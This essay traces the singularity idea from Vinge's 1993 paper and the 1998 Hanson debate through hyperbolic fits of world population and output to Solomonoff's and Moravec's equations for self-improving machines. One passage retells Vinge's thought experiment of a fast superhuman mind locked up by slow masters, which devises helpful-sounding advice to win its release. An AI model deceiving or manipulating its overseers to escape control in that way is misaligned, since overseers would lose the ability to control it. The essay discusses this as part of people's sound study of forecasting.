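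In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge preferred the image of a black hole's event horizon, which outsiders can't see beyond, to that of its center, where the equations of general relativity fail. The horizon seems to fit his argument better, because nothing special happens there to someone falling through it, and a superhuman mind presumably wouldn't find its own world unintelligible. Vinge had granted in 1998 that a person who became more than human would see the change as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he doubted that someone would still be the same person after so large a change. He thought it odd, for example, to call a child simply an enhanced embryo, even though the child contains everything that was in the embryo.

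His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) leaves out the unwritable story. A few people come out of suspended animation some fifty million years from now and find the Earth empty. One of them reasons that humanity didn't die out, but had learned to raise its own intelligence by about 2200 and then gone on to goals that no earlier human could understand. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, quotes the character's definition of a Singularity as a place where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The character adds that these models are beyond human intelligence.

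Physicists would recognise the character's first claim, since the planetary picture of the atom broke down and they had to find a new model, which they did. The second claim, that people can't find or use the new models, is Vinge's addition and is much harder to support.

### The NASA paper of 1993

Vinge gave his fullest account at a NASA symposium in Ohio on 30 and 31 March 1993. The paper, usually known as "The Coming Technological Singularity", is also online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). In it he cites Good's argument and Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, though he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He listed four ways such intelligence might arise: in a computer, in a large network together with its users, through a close link between people and machines, or through biological improvement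 of the human brain.

Vinge expected the singularity within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

The dates rested largely on trends in computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand, and another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubled in power every eighteen months, an often-quoted rate, the first gap would close in 2007 and the second in 2042. Vinge added that if the larger gap was right, the Singularity might never come, because hardware would stop improving once its design became too complicated for people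 to manage.

In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), Vinge describes the Singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also calls it "an exponential runaway", although exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. He took from mathematics the idea that a model fails at a singularity.

Vinge also thought that the prediction horizon was getting closer. Writers had once placed incomprehensible technology millions of years ahead, but now they felt a nearby "opaque wall across the future". When he started writing in the 1960s, a new idea took decades to enter the general culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He compared the approaching horizon to the shock wave ahead of a blunt object moving through a gas slightly faster than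 sound, which gets closer to the object as the object speeds up.

### The argument in steps

Vinge never set out his reasoning as a numbered argument, but it amounts to roughly this:

1. Forecasts of human affairs rest on models of agents about as intelligent as people.
2. Once more intelligent agents exist, they will come to drive events.
3. People can't model the choices of minds better than their own.
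4. So forecasts of human affairs fail from the time such minds take over.

Intelligence corresponds to the neglected term in the earlier worked example, where the modeller dropped crowding because it was small. Human intelligence was never small, but forecasters could leave it out because it hardly changed over the centuries their data covered. Suppose the economy's growth rate is 2% multiplied by I^p, where I is the intelligence of the most capable agents, people count as 1, and p is unknown. One raised to any power is one, so historical data, however plentiful, fit every value of p equally well. If I rises to 10, growth stays at 2% when p is 0, but it becomes 20% when p is 1 and 200% when p is 2.

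The steps can fail separately. Much of the best criticism came from a discussion that the economist Robin Hanson organised. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes how it was set up. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, including Good. Thirteen did, though Good wasn't one of them. Vinge replied to each of the thirteen, and an open email debate followed from 6 to 20 September.

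### Forecasts that don't depend on minds

The physicist Michael Nielsen disputed the first premise, arguing that some forecasts rest on the laws of nature and so hold for any agent, however intelligent. If relativity is right, no mind will send a signal faster than light. Quantum mechanics likewise forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, which physicists discovered only in 1982, although they had known the underlying principles since the 1920s. Vinge granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain, which contradicts the character in *Marooned in Realtime* who guesses that people would eventually achieve any goal they could state objectively.

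But physical limits don't settle most of what people want to know about the future. Knowing the speed of light doesn't help anyone forecast wages or wars. So the first premise still stands for politics, economics and culture, where forecasts were often poor to begin with. Hanson thought that prediction gets gradually harder the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than becoming impossible at a particular point.

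Nielsen also doubted the second premise. He argued that very intelligent people often have no wish to run things, citing the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for President. He added that people and bacteria arguably both dominate the Earth, but mostly need different things from it. The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected a surge in progress but no discontinuity.

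Vinge's 1993 paper contains part of an answer. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend ten years thinking up helpful-sounding advice that would lead to release, while about five minutes passed for the masters. Vinge also argued that economic and military competition would make every advance in automation too valuable for its owners to hold back. These points make the second premise plausible but don't establish it. The prisoner still depends on the masters to open the door, and Vinge himself called Nielsen's comparison with bacteria especially interesting.

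The prisoner is also the wrong kind of mind for the third premise, because it is only faster than a human mind. Vinge called fast thinking at a human level "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with a "strong" form that differs in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Weak superhumanity might be enough for machines to take over events, as in the second premise, but an ordinary human could follow such a machine's reasoning given enough time. The argument therefore works only if the minds that come to drive events are superhuman in the strong sense.

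### The goldfish and the novelist

Vinge defended the third premise mainly by comparison. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly 1995), he said that the closest analogy was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom, and that things beyond the Singularity were "completely unknowable". In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he imagined bringing Mark Twain forward to the twenty-first century. Twain would understand it within a day or two and probably have a very good time, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge told the magazine Reason that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

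Vinge's comparisons with Mark Twain and the goldfish are about understanding, but his argument is about prediction. Twain could have followed an explanation of the present, but he could hardly have predicted it. Prediction therefore already fails over a century or so of ordinary progress, and as a limit on prediction the Singularity would be unusual mainly for coming soon and suddenly. A world that people couldn't understand even with a guide would be new, but the evidence that the Singularity would produce one is mostly the goldfish comparison.

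Hanson replied to the goldfish comparison by arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because they are some number of steps down a ladder of intelligence. People have language, logic and a theory of computation, which let them describe minds quite unlike their own. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared the difference between people and superhumans to that between a computer with a small memory and one with a large memory. The small computer is slower and can't take on some jobs, but it is still a computer, unlike a wristwatch.

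Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by the rest of the mind. He was willing to defend a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively" different from past progress and harder to know about. In a later interview with the writer Blaschke, he again described the world after the singularity as "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

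Campbell's verdict that the story couldn't be written is weaker evidence for a limit on prediction than it looks. Classics of Science Fiction calls his reasoning silly, since he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. That objection isn't quite fair, because a writer can describe a rocket without building one but can't give a character a brilliant thought without thinking of it first. But the difficulty is in producing the thoughts. A novelist who is bad at chess can still write about a world champion and get the match results right, as long as the story doesn't show the moves. A novelist can also imitate a fast mind by spending a month on what the character works out in a second.

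### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

A weak chess player can't predict a master's next move. If she could do so reliably, she would be as good as the master. But she can predict that she will lose. Under the standard formula for Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, someone rated d points above an opponent can expect this share of the points:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 400 points this is 91%, and for 800 points it is 99%. The gap alone gives a good forecast of the result, so the forecaster needs to know nothing about the moves. The third premise is too strong as it stands, because a forecaster who cannot model a better mind's choices can still predict what those choices will achieve.

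The forecast depends on knowing what the master wants. If she is trying to lose, or to win with the prettiest finish, her rating is a poor guide to the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about superintelligence in Hanson's discussion. People would create these minds and might be able to influence their values, and powerful minds would tend to make the world fit their values. Someone who knew those values could then predict a good deal. Bostrom recognized that a mistake could produce a superintelligence with values its makers never intended. Even knowing the values might not be enough, he added, since it could be very hard to work out what arrangement of the world would best satisfy them.

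The losing player also can't predict which of her pieces will be left at the end. People asking what will happen to them after superhuman minds arrive are in a similar position, unless those minds have goals that concern people directly. So Vinge's conclusion holds for many of the details people care about, but it doesn't rule out all forecasting.

Another of Bostrom's objections to a general ban on prediction was that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well, because no action now would have foreseeable effects. Vinge didn't accept that consequence. In 1993 he compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things set off. He thought people were free to choose the starting conditions, though they might not know which push was the right one. In 1998 Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had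 stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke his fans for using it that way. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow.

### Benford's resistive term

Among the commentators, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford addressed the mathematics directly. He wrote that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that the world always contains one. He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that breakdowns, power failures and the anger of everyone else would interrupt any small group that tried to race ahead.

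This is only partly right mathematically. If breakdowns waste a tenth of all progress, the short model dx/dt = x² becomes dx/dt = 0.9x², which delays the blow-up from t = 1 to t = 1.11. Resistance can prevent the blow-up only if it takes a growing share of progress as x rises, as the crowding term 0.001x³ does. Benford gave no reason to think that breakdowns or public anger would grow that fast, though they might.

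Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see what form the resistive term took, and he warned that some supposed barriers might be misconceptions. He agreed with Benford that his kind of singularity doesn't imply that anything becomes infinite. He disagreed only with Benford's claim that superhuman minds would still depend on ordinary people for physical power. Vinge expected them to have their own infrastructure before long.

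Vinge's argument doesn't require anything to become infinite, so he could concede that nothing would. In the worked example with crowding, the population levels off at 1,000, and a forecaster using the short model, which omits crowding, still gets the later values badly wrong. Vinge's forecaster would make the same kind of error if a resistive term that nobody has identified were slowing growth.

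He explained what he did mean in a reply to the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had passed on three meanings of "singularity" listed by the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg. These were a transformation into something more than human, the point where an S-shaped curve of progress begins to slow, and a wall or "prediction horizon". Vinge chose the wall as part of what he wanted to convey. He had borrowed the word from general relativity, and ultimately from mathematical modelling, to describe a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to replace it. When Peter McCluskey proposed calling the event "the transcendence", Vinge agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably that it suggested infinity.

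### How soon, and how fast

Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. Hanson now thought the real disagreement was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world beyond recognition over a billion years, but Vinge expected such minds within a few decades and the transformation within a few years of that.

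Vinge's reason was a comparison with natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, which made adaptation several orders of magnitude faster, and he expected machines that run such simulations even faster to bring a similar jump. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had sped up enormously over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

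The first problem means only that other things also speed up progress. The second is more serious, but Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the debate, pointed out that computers might still do too small a share of the world's thinking to affect the total.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. He imagined an essay from 2050 explaining why the Singularity had obviously never been possible, and suggested "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" as the reason. Under this hypothesis, the most a software system can achieve would rise only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Computers a million times faster would then add only twice as much as computers a thousand times faster, and every attempt to build a really large system would fail. During the email debate, he ranked this kind of failure as the second most likely outcome, after a very sudden Singularity.

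Vinge named a sign that would help to tell whether the Singularity or Murphy's Counterpoint was more likely. If programmers kept specifying exactly how their systems worked, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods, closer to biology, he thought the Singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms of animals. Most AI developers have since turned to neural networks, which they train on data instead of writing out the rules, so by this test the Singularity now looks more likely than it did then.

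## Singularities fitted to the history of economic growth, 1993 to 2024

A few economists and physicists returned to the hyperbolic equation of 1960 while Vinge and his critics were debating a singularity that did not require any quantity to become infinite. They fitted the equation to longer records of population and to economic output. They took it more seriously than most demographers had, partly because economists could by then explain why growth might follow it.

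### More people, more ideas

Economists call an idea such as the plough nonrival because any number of farmers can use it at once, whereas two farmers can't plough with the same ox at the same time. Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it, so a larger population should get more inventions out of the same effort per person. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, worked out what this implies over very long periods.

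In his simplest model, p is the population, A is the level of technology, and the amount of land is fixed.

- Output is A × p^α, with α less than 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less.
- Population rises when people have more than a subsistence income and falls when they have less, as Thomas Malthus had argued. Income per head therefore stays put, and better technology shows up as more people.
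- Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at the rate gp, where g measures how inventive people are.

If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology:

(1/p) dp/dt = gp/(1 − α)

This is dx/dt = x² in different units, and it requires both halves of the feedback loop. With a fixed population, technology would grow only exponentially, as would population if technology improved at a fixed rate regardless of the number of people.

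The economist Charles Jones had objected that the third part overstates how fast technology grows, since each invention may make the next one harder. He wrote dA/dt = gpA^φ, with φ below 1. Kremer showed that this change alone doesn't remove the blow-up. Even if φ is zero, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population is still proportional to p^α.

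The fall in fertility does remove the singularity. In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise slowly, and above a certain income people have fewer children. Once population grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology in Jones's version approaches n/(1 − φ). If population grows 1% a year and φ = 0.5, technology grows 2% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

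### A million years and four separate worlds

Kremer tested the simple equation on 37 growth rates from one million BC to 1990. Population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, by 0.073% between then and 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s. On average, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the equation predicts. Giving more weight to longer periods produces a slope of 0.504 percentage points per billion people. Starting from the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, that slope puts the critical time in 2027, close to the 1960 paper's date.

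The oldest figures are little better than guesses. Kremer replied that random errors would bias the results against his hypothesis. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth from that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow faster than they did. This is a good answer for independent errors, but it doesn't address errors that demographers share because they copied one another. Three other sets of estimates also gave positive slopes, between 0.50 and 0.82.

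He also found something like an experiment in the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more technologically advanced by the time Columbus sailed, and they were. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, and then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which was smaller still, had died out.

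Kremer puts the probability of four regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24. That is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The equation predicts the amounts less well than the order. The next table uses the value of the equation's one free constant that Kremer chose to match the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Equation |
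|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The equation gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual population. The constant is more than six times what the world data suggest. With 407 million people in the Old World in 1500, it implies growth of 1.4% a year and a blow-up about 73 years later, in the 1570s. Kremer attributes some of the mismatch to the quality of the data and to treating the whole Old World as a single pool of ideas. The ranking supports the claim that larger populations innovate faster, but the densities are poor evidence for this curve.

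### The date of 2052

To estimate the date of a singularity, the physicists Johansen and Sornette collected data on world population and world output from the year 0 to 1998, the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790, and five other share indices. All of these had grown faster than exponentially. Johansen and Sornette reported the same critical time for population and for the economic series, 2052 ± 10.

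A shared date is less of a coincidence than it sounds. Suppose technology A and capital K each contribute to the other's growth, with dA/dt proportional to A^θ × K^β. If capital is fixed, technology becomes infinite in finite time only if θ is above 1. If capital also grows out of output, θ + β above 1 is enough, and both must become infinite at the same time because each depends on the other.

The date is uncertain. A plain power law fitted to population gives 2078. Johansen and Sornette added an oscillation whose cycles get shorter as the critical time approaches, to get an earlier and apparently firmer date. This cut the typical error from about 111 million people to 30 million, but it added three constants to a model fitted to only 19 population figures. The best such fit gave 2056, and another gave 2079. For the Dow, the two best fits were equally good to within one part in ten thousand,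 but their dates differed by seven years. The better one projected that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018 to 2020. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

They also refitted the population curve without the most recent figures, which shows how the answer would have changed over time. The table also includes the 1960 result and a newer one by the physicists Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, from *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025).

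| Last population figure | Fit by | Critical time | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2027 | 69 |
| 1970 | Johansen and Sornette | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | Johansen and Sornette | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | Johansen and Sornette | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | Johansen and Sornette | 2056 | 58 |
| Late 1999 | Johansen and Sornette | 2062 | 62 |
| 2020 | Bellina and colleagues | 2084 | 64 |

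The formulas differ somewhat, but for six decades the fitted singularity has stayed about 60 years away. On a hyperbolic curve, the percentage growth rate equals a constant divided by the time left. Once the growth rate stops rising, the time left stops shrinking, and each new year of data moves the date about a year later. Johansen and Sornette's range of ± 10 years covers all of their eight versions of the data except the one that ends in 1970. Bellina and colleagues give an error of only 0.6 years for their date of 2084 because they fix the shape of the curve in advance and make it pass through the population of 2020.

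### A rounded-off singularity

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked, in 1970 by their dating, and they thought this fitted their account because real systems always round singularities off. A coin spinning on a table, for example, rattles faster and faster as it settles. In the idealised equations, it goes round infinitely many times before it stops, but in practice air drag and contact with the table take over shortly before the end. The peak in population growth came about 80 years before 2052, a gap equal to 4% of the two thousand years of data. They took this to mean that humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime. They added that new technology couldn't prevent this transition, since invention helps drive the curve towards the singularity.

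They were vague about the regime, which can't be inferred from a singularity. The possibilities they suggested included a severe and lasting recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the settlement of other planets followed by another acceleration.

The rounding-off is harder to accept as evidence. Accelerating growth and slowing growth both support the theory, so it isn't clear what population figures could have counted against it. The coin also suggests an external limit, such as friction or the size of the planet, but population growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children. The reading still supports the more modest claim that growth of that kind could not continue for long.

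### Adding chance

Neither Kremer nor the physicists fully accounted for chance. An epidemic that killed inventors in 3000 BC, for example, would lower population for a while, delaying later inventions and so lowering population again. Adding an independent error to each data point doesn't capture these lasting effects. David Roodman built a model that captures them while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) presents the work to general readers, and *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives the mathematics.

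Let y be the world's total output in a year. In rough form, the model is

growth rate of y = s × y^B + δ + a random shock

where s and B are constants and δ allows for decay. Shocks arrive at every instant, and each one alters all later growth. If B is above zero, larger economies tend to grow faster in percentage terms, and y can blow up. One can imagine running history many times from the same start. In some runs people invent the wheel a thousand years early, and in others they never do.

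Roodman's preferred fit uses output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and gives B = 0.55, which means that doubling the economy raises its growth rate by 46%. In simulations that start from 2019 output, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data give medians between 2041 and 2060. Under the preferred fit, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

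That last number reflects the model more than the world. When Roodman started the data a million years ago instead, the model gave humanity a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. The same equation, fitted to population alone, gives a median blow-up date of 2175.

Roodman took the doubts about ancient data seriously. His output figures for 10,000 BC and earlier are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income of $400 per person. He found an error in one of two rival estimates of the Stone Age population. It gave half a million people, but its author's own figures for land area and density imply 9.65 million. When Roodman asked the author, Kenneth Weiss, about the discrepancy, Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained a mistake.

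To see how much such errors matter, Roodman divided the oldest output figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, and then multiplied them instead. The median date moved only to 2050 in the first case and 2043 in the second. This suggests that a general bias in the early figures would matter little, but it doesn't test for errors that run in different directions at different dates, which could change the shape of the curve.

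Recent data have problems too. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1997 that standard statistics miss much of the improvement in the quality and variety of goods. In an earlier series of world output, Bradford DeLong therefore multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four. Roodman left out this factor because goods had also improved before 1800, and nobody knows by how much. When both series ended in 2000, switching from Roodman's to DeLong's moved the median from 2031 to 2022.

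### The slowdown since 1960

The random term lets the model fit the recent slowdown without explaining it. Roodman checked where each observed output fell in the range the model predicted from the previous one. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were progressively higher in their ranges, and those from 1960 onwards were progressively lower. Independent shocks shouldn't form runs like these. In effect, the model attributes sixty years of disappointing growth to chance, and its forecasts assume that the run of bad shocks will end.

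Without the shocks, Roodman's B of 0.55 and a blow-up 28 years away imply that the world economy was growing by 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, in 2019. The actual rate was about half that. Bellina and colleagues' curve for world output blows up in 2048, and they report that it implies growth close to the actual 3% a year. But their solution of the equation drops a factor of two, and a curve of their form with about 28 years left grows by 7% a year. With Roodman's B and growth of 3%, the blow-up moves to about 2080, and the date will keep getting later for as long as growth stays at 3%.

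Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth, which follows from simple assumptions about ideas. The standard theory gets steady growth only by assuming that some input grows steadily. Jones's explanation relies on population, but population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at about 1.7%. Roodman therefore thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries could be a temporary departure from a longer acceleration.

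His colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the fall in fertility accounts for both patterns. While extra output led to more people, the feedback loop was complete and growth accelerated. Once it stopped doing so, growth in the leading economies became steady. This explanation has the advantage of an observable cause, and it follows directly from Kremer's model. It also allows growth to accelerate again if output can again buy more of whatever produces ideas, such as AI systems that do research.

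### Terms that remove the infinity

Roodman lists things his equations neglect that would matter near a blow-up. One is that real economies move in steps, because building a factory or training an inventor takes time. This is the main objection of Bellina and colleagues, who argue that the infinity appears only when the steps shrink to zero, and that a step-by-step model continues past the supposed singularity.

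They are right about the infinity, but it makes less difference than they suggest. If dx/dt = x² starts at x = 1 and is advanced in steps of 0.1, x is only about 6 at t = 1, where the continuous solution is infinite. By t = 1.5 it is about 16,000, and by t = 1.7 it has 14 digits. The number of digits then roughly doubles with each step. On the same point, Roodman says that output would not go to infinity but would still get "stupendously big".

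Roodman also added natural resources to his model. With a fixed stock of resources, the economy still exploded, because the fixed stock lowered the returns to everything else, but not enough to prevent the explosion. He then let resources renew themselves slowly while production used them up. The explosion began as before, but then resources collapsed and output fell to zero.

A simpler case shows why depletion prevents a singularity where scarcity doesn't. Let growth be x²R, where R is a resource that starts at 1, and let each unit of growth use up a thousandth of the original amount. R then falls in a straight line as x rises, so growth is almost exactly x² − 0.001x³. This is the equation for the crowded population from the beginning, and x levels off near 1,000. If x also needs upkeep, it then declines because no resource is left to replace what wears out.

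Roodman doesn't offer the collapse as a forecast. His simulated economy keeps investing the same way as its resources run out, whereas real people would presumably notice and invest differently. He concludes more generally that a system with feedback this strong is unstable and may shoot up or crash, so the steady growth that economists usually study may be a poor guide to the long run.

### When inventions go out of date

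*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) assumes that inventors mostly combine existing inventions. If any pair can combine, the number of new inventions a year is proportional to N², where N is the number so far, and N becomes infinite at a finite critical time. Fitting the model to United States patents since 1980 gives a critical time of 2027.

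The fit is weak evidence that such a blow-up is coming. Solé and colleagues find that patents before then followed slower growth laws, and note that changes in patent office policy affected the numbers. Bellina and colleagues find exponential growth and no singularity in the same country's patents since 1900.

The added term is ageing. Few engineers now build on the details of steam pumps. Solé and colleagues multiply the chance that an invention gets used by e^(−γ) for every invention made since, where γ is a small number. The stock of usable inventions can then never exceed 1/γ, however many exist, and the rule becomes

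dN/dt = μ[(1 − e^(−γN))/γ]²

where μ is a constant. While N is small this is almost exactly μN². When N is large, the bracket stops growing and inventions arrive at a constant rate, so N rises in a straight line.

With μ = 1, γ = 0.001 and N = 1 at the start, N is 9.78 at t = 0.9, which matches two of the four rules in the report's first table to the last digit. N reaches 188 at t = 1 and about 3,600 at t = 1.01, then rises by about a million per unit of time. So a curve that looks hyperbolic until t = 0.9 can also end as a straight line.

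If old inventions instead fade more slowly, as a power of their age, the number of new ones is proportional to N^(k(1 − γ)), where k is how many inventions go into each new one and γ now measures how fast the old ones fade. N has a singularity if that exponent is above 1. For γ = 0.6, forgetting prevents a singularity when inventions combine in pairs, which gives an exponent of 0.8, but not when they combine in threes, which gives 1.2.

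### One curve or several jumps

All these fits assume that one rule has governed growth throughout. In 2000, Hanson instead described the history of world output as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the last.

A sum like this can look like continuous acceleration. Suppose an economy has 1,000 units of farming, growing by 0.1% a year, and one unit of industry, growing by 2%. At first the total grows by about 0.1% a year. After 364 years the two parts are equal and the total grows by about 1%, and after 600 years it grows by almost 2%. The total's growth rate has risen about twentyfold although each part has grown at a constant rate, and there is no critical time.

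The data don't clearly favour either account. Hanson himself plotted world output against the time left until 2050 and got a reasonably straight line, as a hyperbolic curve should give, with wiggles at the transitions. Kremer looked for a break at the industrial revolution and found none in the full record, but one appears if the record stops in 1960. Roodman's test firmly rejects a single exponential, but it doesn't rule out several in succession. The growth between 1820 and 1913 was also unlikely under his model, as one would expect if industry had been a separate jump.

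The two accounts disagree most about the future. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a particular date, while the current exponential growth could continue indefinitely unless a new exponential overtakes it. Hanson expected another jump, to an economy that doubles in a matter of days. Roodman points out that if such jumps kept coming, each faster than the last, they would add up to a singularity. That would require infinitely many jumps, and Hanson's record contains two, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

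## Equations for self-improving machines, 1985 to 2026

Infinitely many jumps in growth, each faster than the last, seem far-fetched for a whole economy but are easier to imagine for computers that design better computers, because each generation could finish its work sooner than the one before. Good described such a cycle in 1965 without any growth equations. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, wrote equations for it and found that their solutions become infinite on a definite date.

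### Solomonoff's computer scientists

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing halves every four years. He also assumed that computer scientists cause this fall, so doubling their number would halve the price in two years. Once machines could do their work, money could buy additional computer scientists in the form of machines, and the same money would buy more of them as computing became cheaper.

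Let c be the size of the computer science community, with the human members alone counting as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

where A is 0.173, the value that makes x double every four years when c = 1. Eliminating x leaves

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes this equation similar to the short model, and c becomes infinite for any positive R. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a second community as large as the human one (R = 1), Solomonoff gives a critical time of 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending, he gives 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as the first figure. Solving the equation exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.

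In 1985 he also guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain would cost $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 on would make R equal to 0.1 and put the infinity in about 2036.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, most likely in their assumption that the price of computing would keep falling steadily. Each stage of that fall had needed a new technology, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

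He did expect the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He compared the effect to relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and the rest of a century's discoveries all arriving in one year. But with R = 0.1, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold and reaches a hundredfold only about six weeks before the critical time. His forecast therefore depends on the equation holding near the end, where he expected it to fail.

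Ord expresses the idea as a series. Suppose that digital researchers do all the work of doubling computer speed and run on the computers they design. If the first doubling takes two years, they then run twice as fast and finish the next in one. As in the earlier example of a population whose doubling time kept halving, the intervals have a finite sum, here 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

### Moravec's exponent and Kurzweil's logarithm

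Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began in 1999 with an even stronger feedback. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes the equations. Moravec let X stand for the world's knowledge and supposed that computer speed is e^X. People add knowledge at a constant rate, which by itself makes speed grow exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed. Together these give

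dX/dt = 1 + e^X

The neglected term here is the machines' contribution. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years. Twenty years before the critical time, the machines contribute about a thousandth as much as people do. They contribute a third as much four years before it, and the same amount two years before it.

Moravec came to think this feedback too optimistic and asked how weak it could be and still produce an infinity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote an exponent a little above 1 as (n + 1)/n:

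dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. With n = 1, this is the short model. With n = 10, the exponent in the differential equation is 1.1 and the singularity comes at t = 10. As n increases, the singularity comes later and the curve approaches an ordinary exponential.

He then looked for rules between these and the exponential. The rule dx/dt = x(1 + log x) grows faster than x but more slowly than any higher power of x. Its solution is 5.6 at t = 1, about 600 at t = 2 and about 190 million at t = 3, and it never becomes infinite. This growth is doubly exponential, because the exponent grows exponentially. Squaring the bracket brings the singularity back, at t = 1.

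Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word familiar to a wide public, rejected the idea of a mathematical singularity. In a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, he said he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1. He could justify dA/dt = A log A by thinking of a network. When a network doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. He thought that long-run data on computing already showed doubly exponential growth, but he doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

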